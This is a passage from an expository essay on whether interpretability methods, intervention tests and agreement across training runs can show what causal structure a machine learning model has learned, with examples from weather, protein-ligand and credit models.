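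To test the account, a researcher runs the network on DEFF and copies the activity that supposedly stores the result for the first pair. The researcher then pastes that activity into the same place while the network runs on AABC. If the account is right, the network continues as if neither pair matched, and its answer changes to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect. Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind when it replaced Texas with California inside Claude.

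The researcher also has to decide where in the network to look for the result, which might be stored in a few neurons or spread over many, as shape and colour are in the rotated network from the earlier example. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a function that converts the layer's activity into new variables, one group of which represents the result. They swap that group, then convert the variables back into layer activity. They use gradient descent to find a map that makes the swaps succeed as often as possible.

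### Too many accounts pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these single out one account of a network's algorithm, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logical steps can compute XOR in several ways. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

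The researchers used swaps to test just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed perfectly, with perfect matches for both. They also worked in the other direction and found 85 circuits within the network that compute XOR on their own. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways.

These totals exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible accounts. The difference in location doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. But the test also accepted two different algorithms in a network whose every weight was known, and their counting method cannot explain this.

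When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but say that someone would have to show why.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result: if the alignment map can be any reversible function, the swap test can match a network to any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

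- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer can lead to every possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network and the algorithm give the same answers.

The result depends mostly on the assumptions about the layers. If a layer loses no information about the input, its activity is different for every input. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from the activity and assign it whatever intermediate results the chosen algorithm would have. After some of these results are swapped, the map can convert the new combination into activity that leads to the predicted answer. The map works like an enormous lookup table, so the match provides no information about how the network computes.

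A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that a computer could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. They tested Pythia models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible map, the swaps had the predicted effect on new examples almost every time, even in models with random weights that could not do the task. In those cases the map must have supplied the algorithm, while the network only preserved the information. But in a separate experiment with the matching-pairs task, one of three candidate algorithms never did better than about 50 per cent, which the researchers attribute to a map that was still not flexible enough.

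*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this theorem to an older philosophical argument that almost any object would count as running almost any program, given enough freedom in translating physical states into computational ones. The theorem shows that requiring the right behaviour under interventions does not block this argument on its own, although philosophers had presumed that stricter conditions of this kind would.

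### What could narrow them down

The obvious remedy is to limit the alignment map, and many researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate a layer's activity but cannot bend it. This restriction worked fairly well in the experiment with Pythia, since linear maps came close to perfect accuracy on the largest model only when it was fully trained. But a linear map can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and growing evidence suggests that networks store some information this way. Researchers therefore have to choose between a test that may overlook the right account and one that may accept almost any account, which is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper.

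Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, a more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

A better approach is to report how complicated a map an account needs to pass the test, and to run the same test on an untrained network. As Pythia learned the task, simpler and simpler maps were enough. If an account passes with a simple map in the trained network but fails with the same kind of map in an untrained one, the evidence for it is much stronger than a high score alone. Researchers still have to decide how complicated a map they will allow, and Sutter and colleagues note that the same question was never settled for probes.

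Méloux and colleagues discuss several other remedies. One is to choose the simplest account, but in their experiments this did not narrow the choice to one, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account because it uses one more neuron. A more promising idea is to require an account to cover all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. The search for damaging combinations by Bushnaq and colleagues is a step toward this, because it tests the parts that an account treats as irrelevant. Researchers can also require an account to pass several kinds of test, such as the proofs of accuracy that Wu and colleagues used in the dispute over group multiplication.

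Another response is to accept that there may be several good accounts. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If engineers only want to predict or control a network, any account that lets them do so may be good enough. But this doesn't help someone who claims that a network's steps match those of a disease, because accounts with different steps can't all support that claim.

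### Causes of the output and causes of the event

The word "causal" in "causal abstraction" refers to causes within the network. A swap is an intervention in Woodward's sense, but it changes the network's internal state, so it shows what causes the output, not what causes the event in the world. If a network forecasts storms from photographs of a barometer, swapping the activity that stores the needle's position might change the forecast as expected every time, even though the needle doesn't cause storms.

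In the pneumonia case, swaps might show whether the network represents treatment as a step between asthma and its estimate of risk, but they would not show that treatment protects the patients. If the researchers found no such step, the network might still have one, stored in a form that their map could not detect.

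## Can tests of behaviour take the place of transparency?

Researchers who can't work out what algorithm a network has learned can still intervene on the things it responds to and see whether its answers change as they should. Each intervention that the network handles correctly rules out some shortcuts, such as forecasting storms from a barometer's needle. A theorem from 2024 gives conditions under which a network that handles every intervention correctly must have captured the causes.

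### Recovering causes from decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, define an agent as anything that makes decisions to achieve a goal. A classifier is an agent because it chooses a label. Utility measures how well a decision turns out, and depends on the decision and on variables in the world, some of which cause others. Regret is the average utility the agent loses by not making the best decision.

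Richens and Everitt consider a test in which someone intervenes on the variables, tells an agent what the intervention is, and records the agent's decision. They prove that if the agent has no regret under any intervention in a large class, its decisions reveal a full causal model of everything that affects the utility, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities.

As an example, a program decides whether a boat should sail. Staying in harbour is worth 0, sailing in calm weather is worth 1, and sailing in a storm is worth −1. A storm comes with probability 0.8 when the air pressure is low and 0.1 when it is normal. An outsider who knows the payoffs but not these probabilities can recover them from the program's decisions:

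1. Tell the program that someone will force the pressure low with probability q, and will otherwise guarantee calm weather. If p is the probability of a storm at low pressure, sailing is worth q(1 − 2p) + (1 − q) = 1 − 2pq on average.
2. Raise q from 0 to 1 and note where the decision changes. A program without regret stops sailing when 1 − 2pq falls below 0, which happens here at q = 0.625.
3. Solve for p. The change comes at q = 1/(2p), so p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.
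4. Repeat with the pressure forced to normal and a guaranteed storm as the alternative. The program now starts sailing at q = 1/(2(1 − p)), or about 0.556, which gives p = 0.1.

A storm is more likely when someone forces the pressure down, so pressure causes storms. Storms can't also cause the pressure, because the theory assumes no causal loops. Another round that leaves the pressure alone gives the overall probability of a storm. If that probability is 0.24, the pressure must be low 20 per cent of the time, which completes the causal model. With more variables, the outsider works backwards from the utility to its direct causes, then to their causes.

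A program that relied on a barometer's needle would fail the test. If someone pushed the needle down on a day with normal pressure, the program would stay in harbour and miss a trip worth 0.8 on average.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent does well under all "local" interventions, which set or shift a variable without regard to the values of the others, and under random mixtures of them.
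- The variables include every common cause, and the outsider knows what the variables are and how the utility depends on them. The agent need not observe them all.
- The best decision depends on the state of the world. If sailing were always best, the program's decisions would reveal nothing.
- The decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility. This is true of most forecasts but not of medical treatment.
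- No cause is hidden by coincidence. For example, a variable might change how widely the utility varies but not its average, and then it would never change the best decision.

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that the result still holds when decisions affect the environment. Richens and Everitt also relaxed the requirement that decisions be perfect. If the agent's regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the recovered model may omit weak causal connections.

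### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers prediction, among other tasks, but a good held-out score is not enough to meet its conditions, because a held-out test involves no interventions. Passing only a few intervention tests is not enough either. Richens and Everitt expect that some causal knowledge could still be recovered from a model that has passed only a few, but they don't prove how much.

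The theorem also does not imply that training produces causal models. A network trained on passive records usually can't have low regret under all interventions, because several causal structures fit the same records. Richens and Everitt call this a hidden causal discovery problem. To solve it, the network would need data from interventions or a further assumption that settles the direction of causation.

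A post on the forum LessWrong, *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, praises the result but makes two objections. One is that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas the agent in the result is told of every intervention directly. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting without this information is harder, so any agent that can do it could also adapt with the information. That is correct, but few real models qualify. For example, a program that receives only the needle's position cannot detect that someone has pushed the needle.

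The other objection is that the theorem concerns behaviour, not internal structure. A researcher could question the same person about sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness, or about diet, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. The procedure would produce a different causal model each time, and the person need not store either one in that form. The objection seems right insofar as "world model" suggests a component inside the agent. A huge table listing the best decision for every intervention would satisfy the theorem without containing any intermediate steps.

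### From interventions to goals

In a later paper, *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study an agent that has to achieve many goals in one unchanging environment. The agent can see the environment's whole state and receives goals such as "reach state A, then state B". The depth of a goal is the number of steps it contains. They prove that an agent that is good enough at deep goals must encode the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

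To extract such a probability, they offer the agent a choice between two goals. It can try to make an action lead to a certain state at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. If the action has an 80 per cent chance of leading there, a good agent changes its choice when k is near 80 out of 100. The error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability, n is the depth of the goals and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to a perfect agent. With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 for a depth of 101 and 0.03 for a depth of 401.

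Richens and colleagues tested this in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee. Even so, the average error was low, and it fell as depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

This extension requires less causal knowledge of an agent than the original theorem does. If two variables change in the same time step, an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which causes the other. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no model of the environment, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could extract one from their choices. A weather network takes no actions and pursues no goals, so the extension doesn't apply to it.

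Two later papers extend this result, and the second also proves a limit. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that agents with a failure rate below one half must encode their environment even if they choose at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over the test goals. It also proves that even a perfect agent's choices do not generally reveal counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in the same case under a different action. For example, suppose half of patients recover if treated and half recover if untreated. The treatment may do nothing, or it may cure some patients and harm just as many others. Both possibilities give the same recovery rates under every intervention.

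The range of goals matters too, since an agent has to learn only the distinctions that its goals test. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one goal contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is only about 46 bits, while a full description of such an environment can require 1,900 separate probabilities.

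### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

Scientists test their models with far fewer interventions than these theorems require, so the choice of tests matters a lot. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, chose four experiments with well-known outcomes for Pangu-Weather, a network trained on global weather data from 1979 to 2017. They started from a long-term average of the atmosphere, which is smoother than the weather on any real day, and corrected the network's output so that this average stayed constant. They then added a local disturbance and watched how it spread.

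The disturbances spread outwards gradually, much as they do in the real atmosphere. Steady heating in the tropics, for instance, set off a train of waves that reached higher latitudes over 20 days. Hakim and Masanam had expected each disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training had limited how fast a signal could travel.

In another experiment, they created an area of low pressure over the North Pacific without the winds that normally go with it. After one hour, air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it was moving at about 10 metres per second and had turned clockwise, and after six it flowed nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. The Earth's rotation turns moving air this way in the northern hemisphere, and the timing was about right.

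They also placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Systems with pressure less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below their surroundings did not intensify, while stronger ones quickly grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all water vapour from the starting conditions, a disturbance that had grown rapidly with the vapour present died out. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour.

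These results are good evidence that the network's forecasts depend on moisture, pressure and wind in roughly the right way, even in conditions unlike its training data. A network that only matched the current weather to similar past days would probably have failed. But Hakim and Masanam judged the results by their general pattern and did not run the same experiments in a conventional weather model. The tests don't establish how accurate the responses were, or whether the network calculates anything like the equations of motion. It could have passed the water vapour test by learning only that storms in dry air tend to weaken.

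### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A law of storm growth learned from moderate storms should also apply to severe ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with another weather network, FourCastNet, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed every training sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which excluded roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms. They then tested the network on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, with pressures below 970 hPa.

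Removing the strong storms cut the data by a quarter, so for comparison the researchers trained other networks on data that kept all the strong storms but lost the same amount at random. They also trained networks on the full data and on data with strong storms removed from only one ocean. For each of the five training sets, they trained five networks with different random seeds.

Networks trained on strong storms predicted the Category 5 storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. Networks trained without strong storms failed to predict them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, these networks predicted that the pressure would stay above 980 hPa, which corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm. When forecasts began with a storm already stronger than any in training, these networks predicted it would weaken. Yet all the networks were about equally accurate on global weather,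 so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

The training data still contained equally low pressures outside the tropics, but those came from storms with a different mechanism and did not help. Examples from another ocean were useful, since networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that such storms would intensify, although less accurately than networks trained on all the data. Smart Cities Dive's *Can AI Accurately Predict Weather?* (2026) similarly reports that AI models could forecast Dubai's record 2024 rainfall because comparable events had occurred elsewhere.

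The failure shows that this training procedure does not produce a rule for storm growth that holds beyond the strongest storms in the training data. The networks may still have learned some physics, since what they learned in one ocean partly carried over to another. The failure is compatible with the results for Pangu-Weather, because the disturbances in those experiments were unfamiliar but not extreme.

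Sun and colleagues also checked a physical relation that holds in the training data. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the wind around a tropical storm approximately satisfies

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, where g is gravity and Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure. On the right, V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre and f reflects the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts violated this relation about equally whether or not the network's training data included strong storms. So a network can predict a storm's strength fairly well without getting the relation between its wind and pressure right.

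Newer models do better on tropical storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 storms. The two in operational use beat a leading conventional forecasting system by a wider margin near the storms than globally. They also reproduced the statistical link between wind and pressure in their fine-tuning data, after a correction for differences in the range of each. This is progress in forecasting, but the study did not remove strong storms from the training data, so it doesn't show whether these models could predict a storm stronger than any in that data.

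Researchers can also search for difficult cases. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used gradient descent to find small changes to the starting conditions that would turn an ordinary hurricane into an extreme one. In their example, Hurricane Fiona (2022) follows a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its pressure falls more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. No observation can show whether such a storm would have developed, so using it as a test would require a trusted physical model.

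### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with the position of the small molecule, or ligand, that binds to it. The best known, AlphaFold 3, placed about 81 per cent of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position on one benchmark, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method.

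Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models by altering the pocket. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP in three different ways:

- with glycine, which has almost no side chain and so removes most of the contacts
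- with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket
- with amino acids of very different size and polarity

All four models placed the ATP in the same position after the change to glycine. After the change to phenylalanine, two left it entirely inside the pocket and the other two moved it only partly, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. The models also mostly kept the ligand in place after the third change.

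CDK2 was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. But three of the four models also kept the ligand in nearly the same position in MEK1, a protein they had not been trained on. In a larger test with 285 protein–ligand pairs, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand correctly in 78 per cent of its high-confidence predictions for the original proteins. After the changes, 42 to 52 per cent still had the ligand in its original position.

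These numbers count against the models only if the ligand really would stop binding. Masters and colleagues did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory, but they simulated the physics of the CDK2 examples. ATP was bound 61 per cent of the time in the original pocket, 42 per cent in the glycine version, and never in the other two. Those two tests are therefore strong evidence that the models do not follow the physics of binding, but the glycine test is much weaker evidence of this than it looks.

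Part of the reason may be that most co-folding models look up related proteins with known sequences and shapes, and changing a few amino acids often doesn't change which relatives they find. The models can then recognise the protein's family and put the ligand where that family usually binds it, a shortcut that works well on natural proteins. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that predictions of protein structure are similarly insensitive to mutations.

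The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. When Masters and colleagues replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with more and more positive charges, two models eventually moved it partly out of the pocket. In another test, they added small chemical groups (methyl groups) to glucose to weaken its binding. A model called Chai-1 moved the glucose away after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. Yet in their simulations, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81 per cent of the time, and binding collapsed only with the second. Chai-1 reacted too early, so a model should not pass such a test just because its prediction changes in the right direction.

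### How far a passed test reaches

Researchers who run an intervention test need a right answer to compare the model's predictions with. Hakim and Masanam had theory and decades of earlier experiments, and Masters and colleagues had simulations. For the pneumonia model, the right answer would be how patients with asthma fare without extra treatment, and no hospital could withhold treatment to find out. Researchers therefore need the evidence Sullivan asks for, which connects a model to the phenomenon, before they can use such a test.

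Researchers also cannot try every intervention. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which a researcher can force to yes, force to no or leave alone, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Random sampling helps if the researcher can define the range of interventions that matters. A model that fails 3 per cent of the interventions in that range would pass 100 random tests in a row less than 5 per cent of the time, so 100 passes are good evidence of a failure rate below 3 per cent. They are not evidence about interventions outside the range, such as a storm stronger than any in the sample, and the calculation does not apply to tests chosen by hand.

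A passed test also applies only to the trained model that was tested. The theorems hold for any agent that performs well enough, however it was trained, but someone still has to check that a retrained agent does. The copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained differed widely on sentences with subject and object swapped. Failures may carry over more reliably when they share a cause in the training data, as they seem to for the storm networks trained without examples of strong storms. Behavioural tests do have the practical advantage that researchers can rerun them on every new version, whereas they may have to analyse a network's internal circuits again from scratch.

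Tests of behaviour are enough for many uses. If a pneumonia model gives the right risks whether or not hospitals treat patients with asthma aggressively, a hospital can use it to decide who needs treatment without knowing how it works, at least for patients like those in the tests.

Passing such tests is good evidence that the model relies on the right causes, but much weaker evidence about its internal steps. In the earlier example, asthma by itself adds 1 point of risk and each unit of treatment removes 3. One network might work out the treatment and then its effect. Another might store just two numbers, −5 for asthma with the usual 2 extra units of treatment and +1 for asthma without them. Both would pass. The second network would fail a test with 1 extra unit of treatment, where the right answer is −2, but a network that also stored −2 would pass it.

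## If many training runs agree, does that show the shared pattern is causal?

Another training run may produce a model that behaves differently, so many researchers train a group of models, called an ensemble, and put the most trust in what the models share.

The 32 weather networks that Beisbart discusses are an ensemble of this kind. In *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models*, Weyn, Durran and colleagues (2021) used the spread between the networks' forecasts to measure uncertainty. In an ideal ensemble, the real weather would be about as far from the average forecast as a typical network's forecast is. For temperatures eight days ahead, the spread was only about 80 per cent of the error in the average forecast, so a typical network's forecast was closer to the average than the real weather was. The networks therefore shared some errors,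 and their agreement made the forecast look more certain than it was. Part of the shared error may come from the measurements of the starting weather, which were the same for every network.

### How much does a good model have to rely on a variable?

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study all the accurate models of a given type at once. They choose a class of models (such as all linear models), a reference model that predicts well, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model f in the class that satisfies

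loss(f) ≤ loss(reference model) + ε.

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

To measure how much a model relies on a variable, Fisher and colleagues shuffle that variable's values between cases, so it carries no information about the outcome. Model reliance is the loss after shuffling divided by the ordinary loss. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set. If even the lowest value is well above 1, no model in the class can predict well without the variable.

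For example, suppose the strength of a storm is the drop in air pressure plus a random amount, each with a variance of 1. The drop in a barometer's needle also has a variance of 1 and has a correlation of 0.9 with the drop in pressure. With squared error as the loss, three simple models compare as follows:

| Prediction | Loss | Reliance on pressure | Reliance on needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure drop | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
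| Average of the two drops | 1.05 | 1.52 | 1.43 |
| Needle drop | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

If these are the only models in the class, the best one is the reference, and ε is 0.1, the Rashomon set contains the first two. Model class reliance on pressure then runs from 1.52 to 3. If ε is 0.2, the set also includes the model that doesn't use pressure, and the range becomes 1 to 3.

Now suppose nobody recorded the pressure. The best linear model multiplies the needle's drop by 0.9 and has a loss of 1.19. Every linear model within 0.1 of that loss has a reliance on the needle between 1.81 and 2.70. All the good models rely on the needle, but pushing it down would not cause a storm.

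Fisher and colleagues prove that model reliance can reflect the effect of a treatment, but only under strong assumptions. The model must give the true average outcome for every combination of treatment and patient characteristics. Those characteristics must include everything that affects both whether patients are treated and their outcomes, and every kind of patient must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Agreement among models cannot establish that these assumptions hold.

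The method can still help show which variables an opaque model relies on. COMPAS is a proprietary program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Fisher and colleagues could not inspect it, so they used records of 3,373 defendants in Florida to study models that imitate its scores. Model class reliance was 1.00 to 1.56 for race and sex, and 1.77 to 3.61 for age, criminal history and whether the charge was a felony. If at least one good imitation relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does, race and sex play at most a modest part in the scores. This finding describes COMPAS and does not explain why people reoffend.

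Fisher and colleagues left open how to compute the range for neural networks. Researchers can retrain a network with many seeds, but this only samples the Rashomon set, so the true range may be wider than the one they see.

### How far do explanations differ?

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), Brunet, Anderson and Zemel compared explanations of credit and insurance decisions. They used Shapley values, which assign each feature the average change in the prediction from adding it to other features. For each of three datasets, they trained 100 models that differed only in the random seed. They also took the best 3 per cent of 1,224 models of several types.

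They then compared the three most important features for the same person in pairs of models. When only the seed differed, the pairs disagreed in 36 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and the version of the method. Among the best models of several types, they disagreed in 60 to 84 per cent. This standard is strict, because it counts a swap between the third and fourth most important features as a disagreement. Contradictions, where a top feature raised the risk in one model and lowered it in the other, were rarer, at 0.2 to 8 per cent of cases when only the seed differed and 7 to 47 per cent among the best models.

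Models that agreed on a prediction did not reliably agree on its explanation. In two of the datasets, these kinds of agreement were almost unrelated, so a person could get the same decision from every model but different reasons for it. Brunet and colleagues also showed that, in linear models, contradictory explanations are more likely when features are strongly correlated.

Some disagreement can come from the explanation method itself. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a popular way of estimating Shapley values uses random samples, so it can give different explanations of one unchanged model. Brunet and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same samples for every model.

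In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks in which only the starting weights, only the data order or only the dropout varied. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer networks close to the best accuracy than varying the other two, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. On tabular data, it also generally led to the least overlap in important features, while on images the three sources of randomness differed less. The number of equally good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes a score for how consistent an explanation is across different types of model that predict equally well.

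### Does averaging help?

An average over many networks has a more stable explanation than a single network. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks per dataset, varying only the starting weights, and averaged them in groups. On one credit dataset, the typical chance that two models' explanations for the same person had the same top five features, with the same directions, was 50 per cent for single networks and 95 per cent for groups of 20. On another, it rose from 0 to about 40 per cent with groups of 12. Ley and colleagues reached the same 40 per cent from only two trained networks by adding slightly altered copies and networks lying between trained pairs. They kept the settings fixed for each dataset, so the results do not show whether explanations would stay the same under other settings.

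This stability is useful to someone who wants a consistent reason for a loan decision, but it is not evidence about causes. Suppose 60 per cent of skin lesion classifiers rely on the mole and 40 per cent on surgical ink. In random groups of 100, the share that relies on ink would usually be within 10 percentage points of 40 per cent. The groups' averaged explanations would therefore be similar, and all would give some weight to ink. Averaging would also hide the most useful finding, that some networks do not rely on the ink. For this reason, Heljakka and colleagues argue that researchers should expose the differences between models instead of trying to remove them.

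*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that all runs of a training procedure share one library of concepts, from which every explanation is built. This makes explanations easier to compare, but two runs could still use the same concepts differently.

### What agreement is evidence of

If two equally accurate models rely on different features, the data do not establish either model's account. Agreement between models is harder to interpret, because it can come from the training procedure, the data or both.

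In the earlier example with two weights, the starting weights determined how much the model relied on the cause and how much on its proxy, so a training procedure can make runs agree. If every run starts with weights between −0.01 and 0.01, every run ends with both weights between 0.49 and 0.51. A thousand runs would all give the cause and the proxy nearly equal weight, although a model that uses only the cause would fit the data just as well. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that a built-in preference can select a model even when the observations don't identify it as the right one.

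The data can also lead every run to the same mistake, as they did with the pneumonia models and with the storm networks trained without strong storms.

A calculation shows how little repeated runs can do about a shared mistake. Suppose a network can rely on either a cause or a shortcut, and researchers cannot tell which is which. There is a 10 per cent chance that the data make every run learn the shortcut. Otherwise, each run independently learns the cause with probability 0.8 and the shortcut with probability 0.2. The probability that a single run has learned the shortcut is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28. If three runs agree, the probability that they have all learned the shortcut is

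(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.9 × 0.8³) ≈ 0.19.

If ten runs agree, the probability of a shared shortcut rises to 51 per cent. Ten independent runs would all find the cause only about 11 per cent of the time, so perfect agreement starts to suggest that the data are forcing every run to the same answer. If chance mistakes were rarer, ten agreeing runs would be more reassuring, but the probability of a shared shortcut would never fall below the original 10 per cent.

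### Which differences between models count?

Philosophers of science discuss this problem as robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that scientists who cannot avoid false simplifications should build several models that simplify in different ways. If all the models give the same result, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification. In Levins's words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the result may instead depend on something all the models share. On Jonah Schupbach's later account, another model adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier models' agreement.

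By this rule, new seeds are good evidence against the suggestion that a result was a fluke of one run, but they leave most other explanations untouched. To rule those out, researchers have to vary something else:

| Possible reason for a shared mistake | What has to differ |
|---|---|
| Chance in one training run | Random seed |
| A preference of the architecture or optimiser | Type of model or training method |
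| The way one hospital treats or records patients | Source of the data |
| A cause that nobody recorded | Variables measured, or an intervention |

The pneumonia models were of very different types, so their agreement about asthma is good evidence that the pattern was in the records. But it is no evidence that asthma itself protects patients, because they all learned from the same kind of records. Records from hospitals that did not treat asthma aggressively would have tested that better than any number of new models.

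Fisher and colleagues showed in a simulation how a shared assumption can mislead. They used only linear models to estimate how much a curved relationship relied on each variable. Their estimated ranges were reliable when the curve was moderate but excluded the true value too often when it was stronger. Larger samples generally made this worse, because the ranges narrowed around a wrong value.

An unrecorded cause is the hardest problem because, as Beisbart notes, researchers cannot rule out that it changes along with the input they are varying. Models trained on the same variables all lack data on that cause.

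### What to report, and what it costs

Someone who claims that a pattern is stable across runs should disclose at least:

- how many independent training runs there were
- what varied between them (starting weights, data order, data source, architecture) and what stayed fixed
- the spread of scores on stress tests as well as on the held-out test
- how often the explanation changed between runs, and how often it changed when they recomputed it for the same model

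Counting networks can overstate the number of training runs. Weyn and colleagues state that their 32 networks came from eight training runs, with four saved versions from each. Agreement among a few runs also leaves room for many exceptions. If three runs all rely on the same feature, up to 63 per cent of all possible runs could still rely on something else, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With ten runs the figure is 26 per cent, and with 100 it is 3 per cent. Settings matter as well as seeds. *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi, 2025) surveys how many kinds of design choices contribute to arbitrary differences between good models.

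Heljakka and colleagues suggest that researchers often ignore differences between training runs partly because measuring them takes extra computing. Weyn and colleagues' network has only 2.7 million weights, but each training run took six to eight days. At that rate, eight runs done one after another would take 48 to 64 days, and 32 would take 192 to 256. Developers rarely train the largest language models twice, so there is usually no second run to compare.

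Methods that take less computation than repeating the full training many times all provide weaker evidence. Weyn and colleagues found nearly as much spread between saved versions from one run as between separate runs, which makes saved versions useful for estimating uncertainty in a forecast. But those versions share their starting weights and early training, when small changes matter most, according to Kwok and colleagues. Repeating only the fine-tuning misses differences that arise in pre-training, and those differences also affected the BERT models' results. Developers can retrain small models many times, but a larger model may learn a different rule, as some did in the experiment on turning statements into questions.
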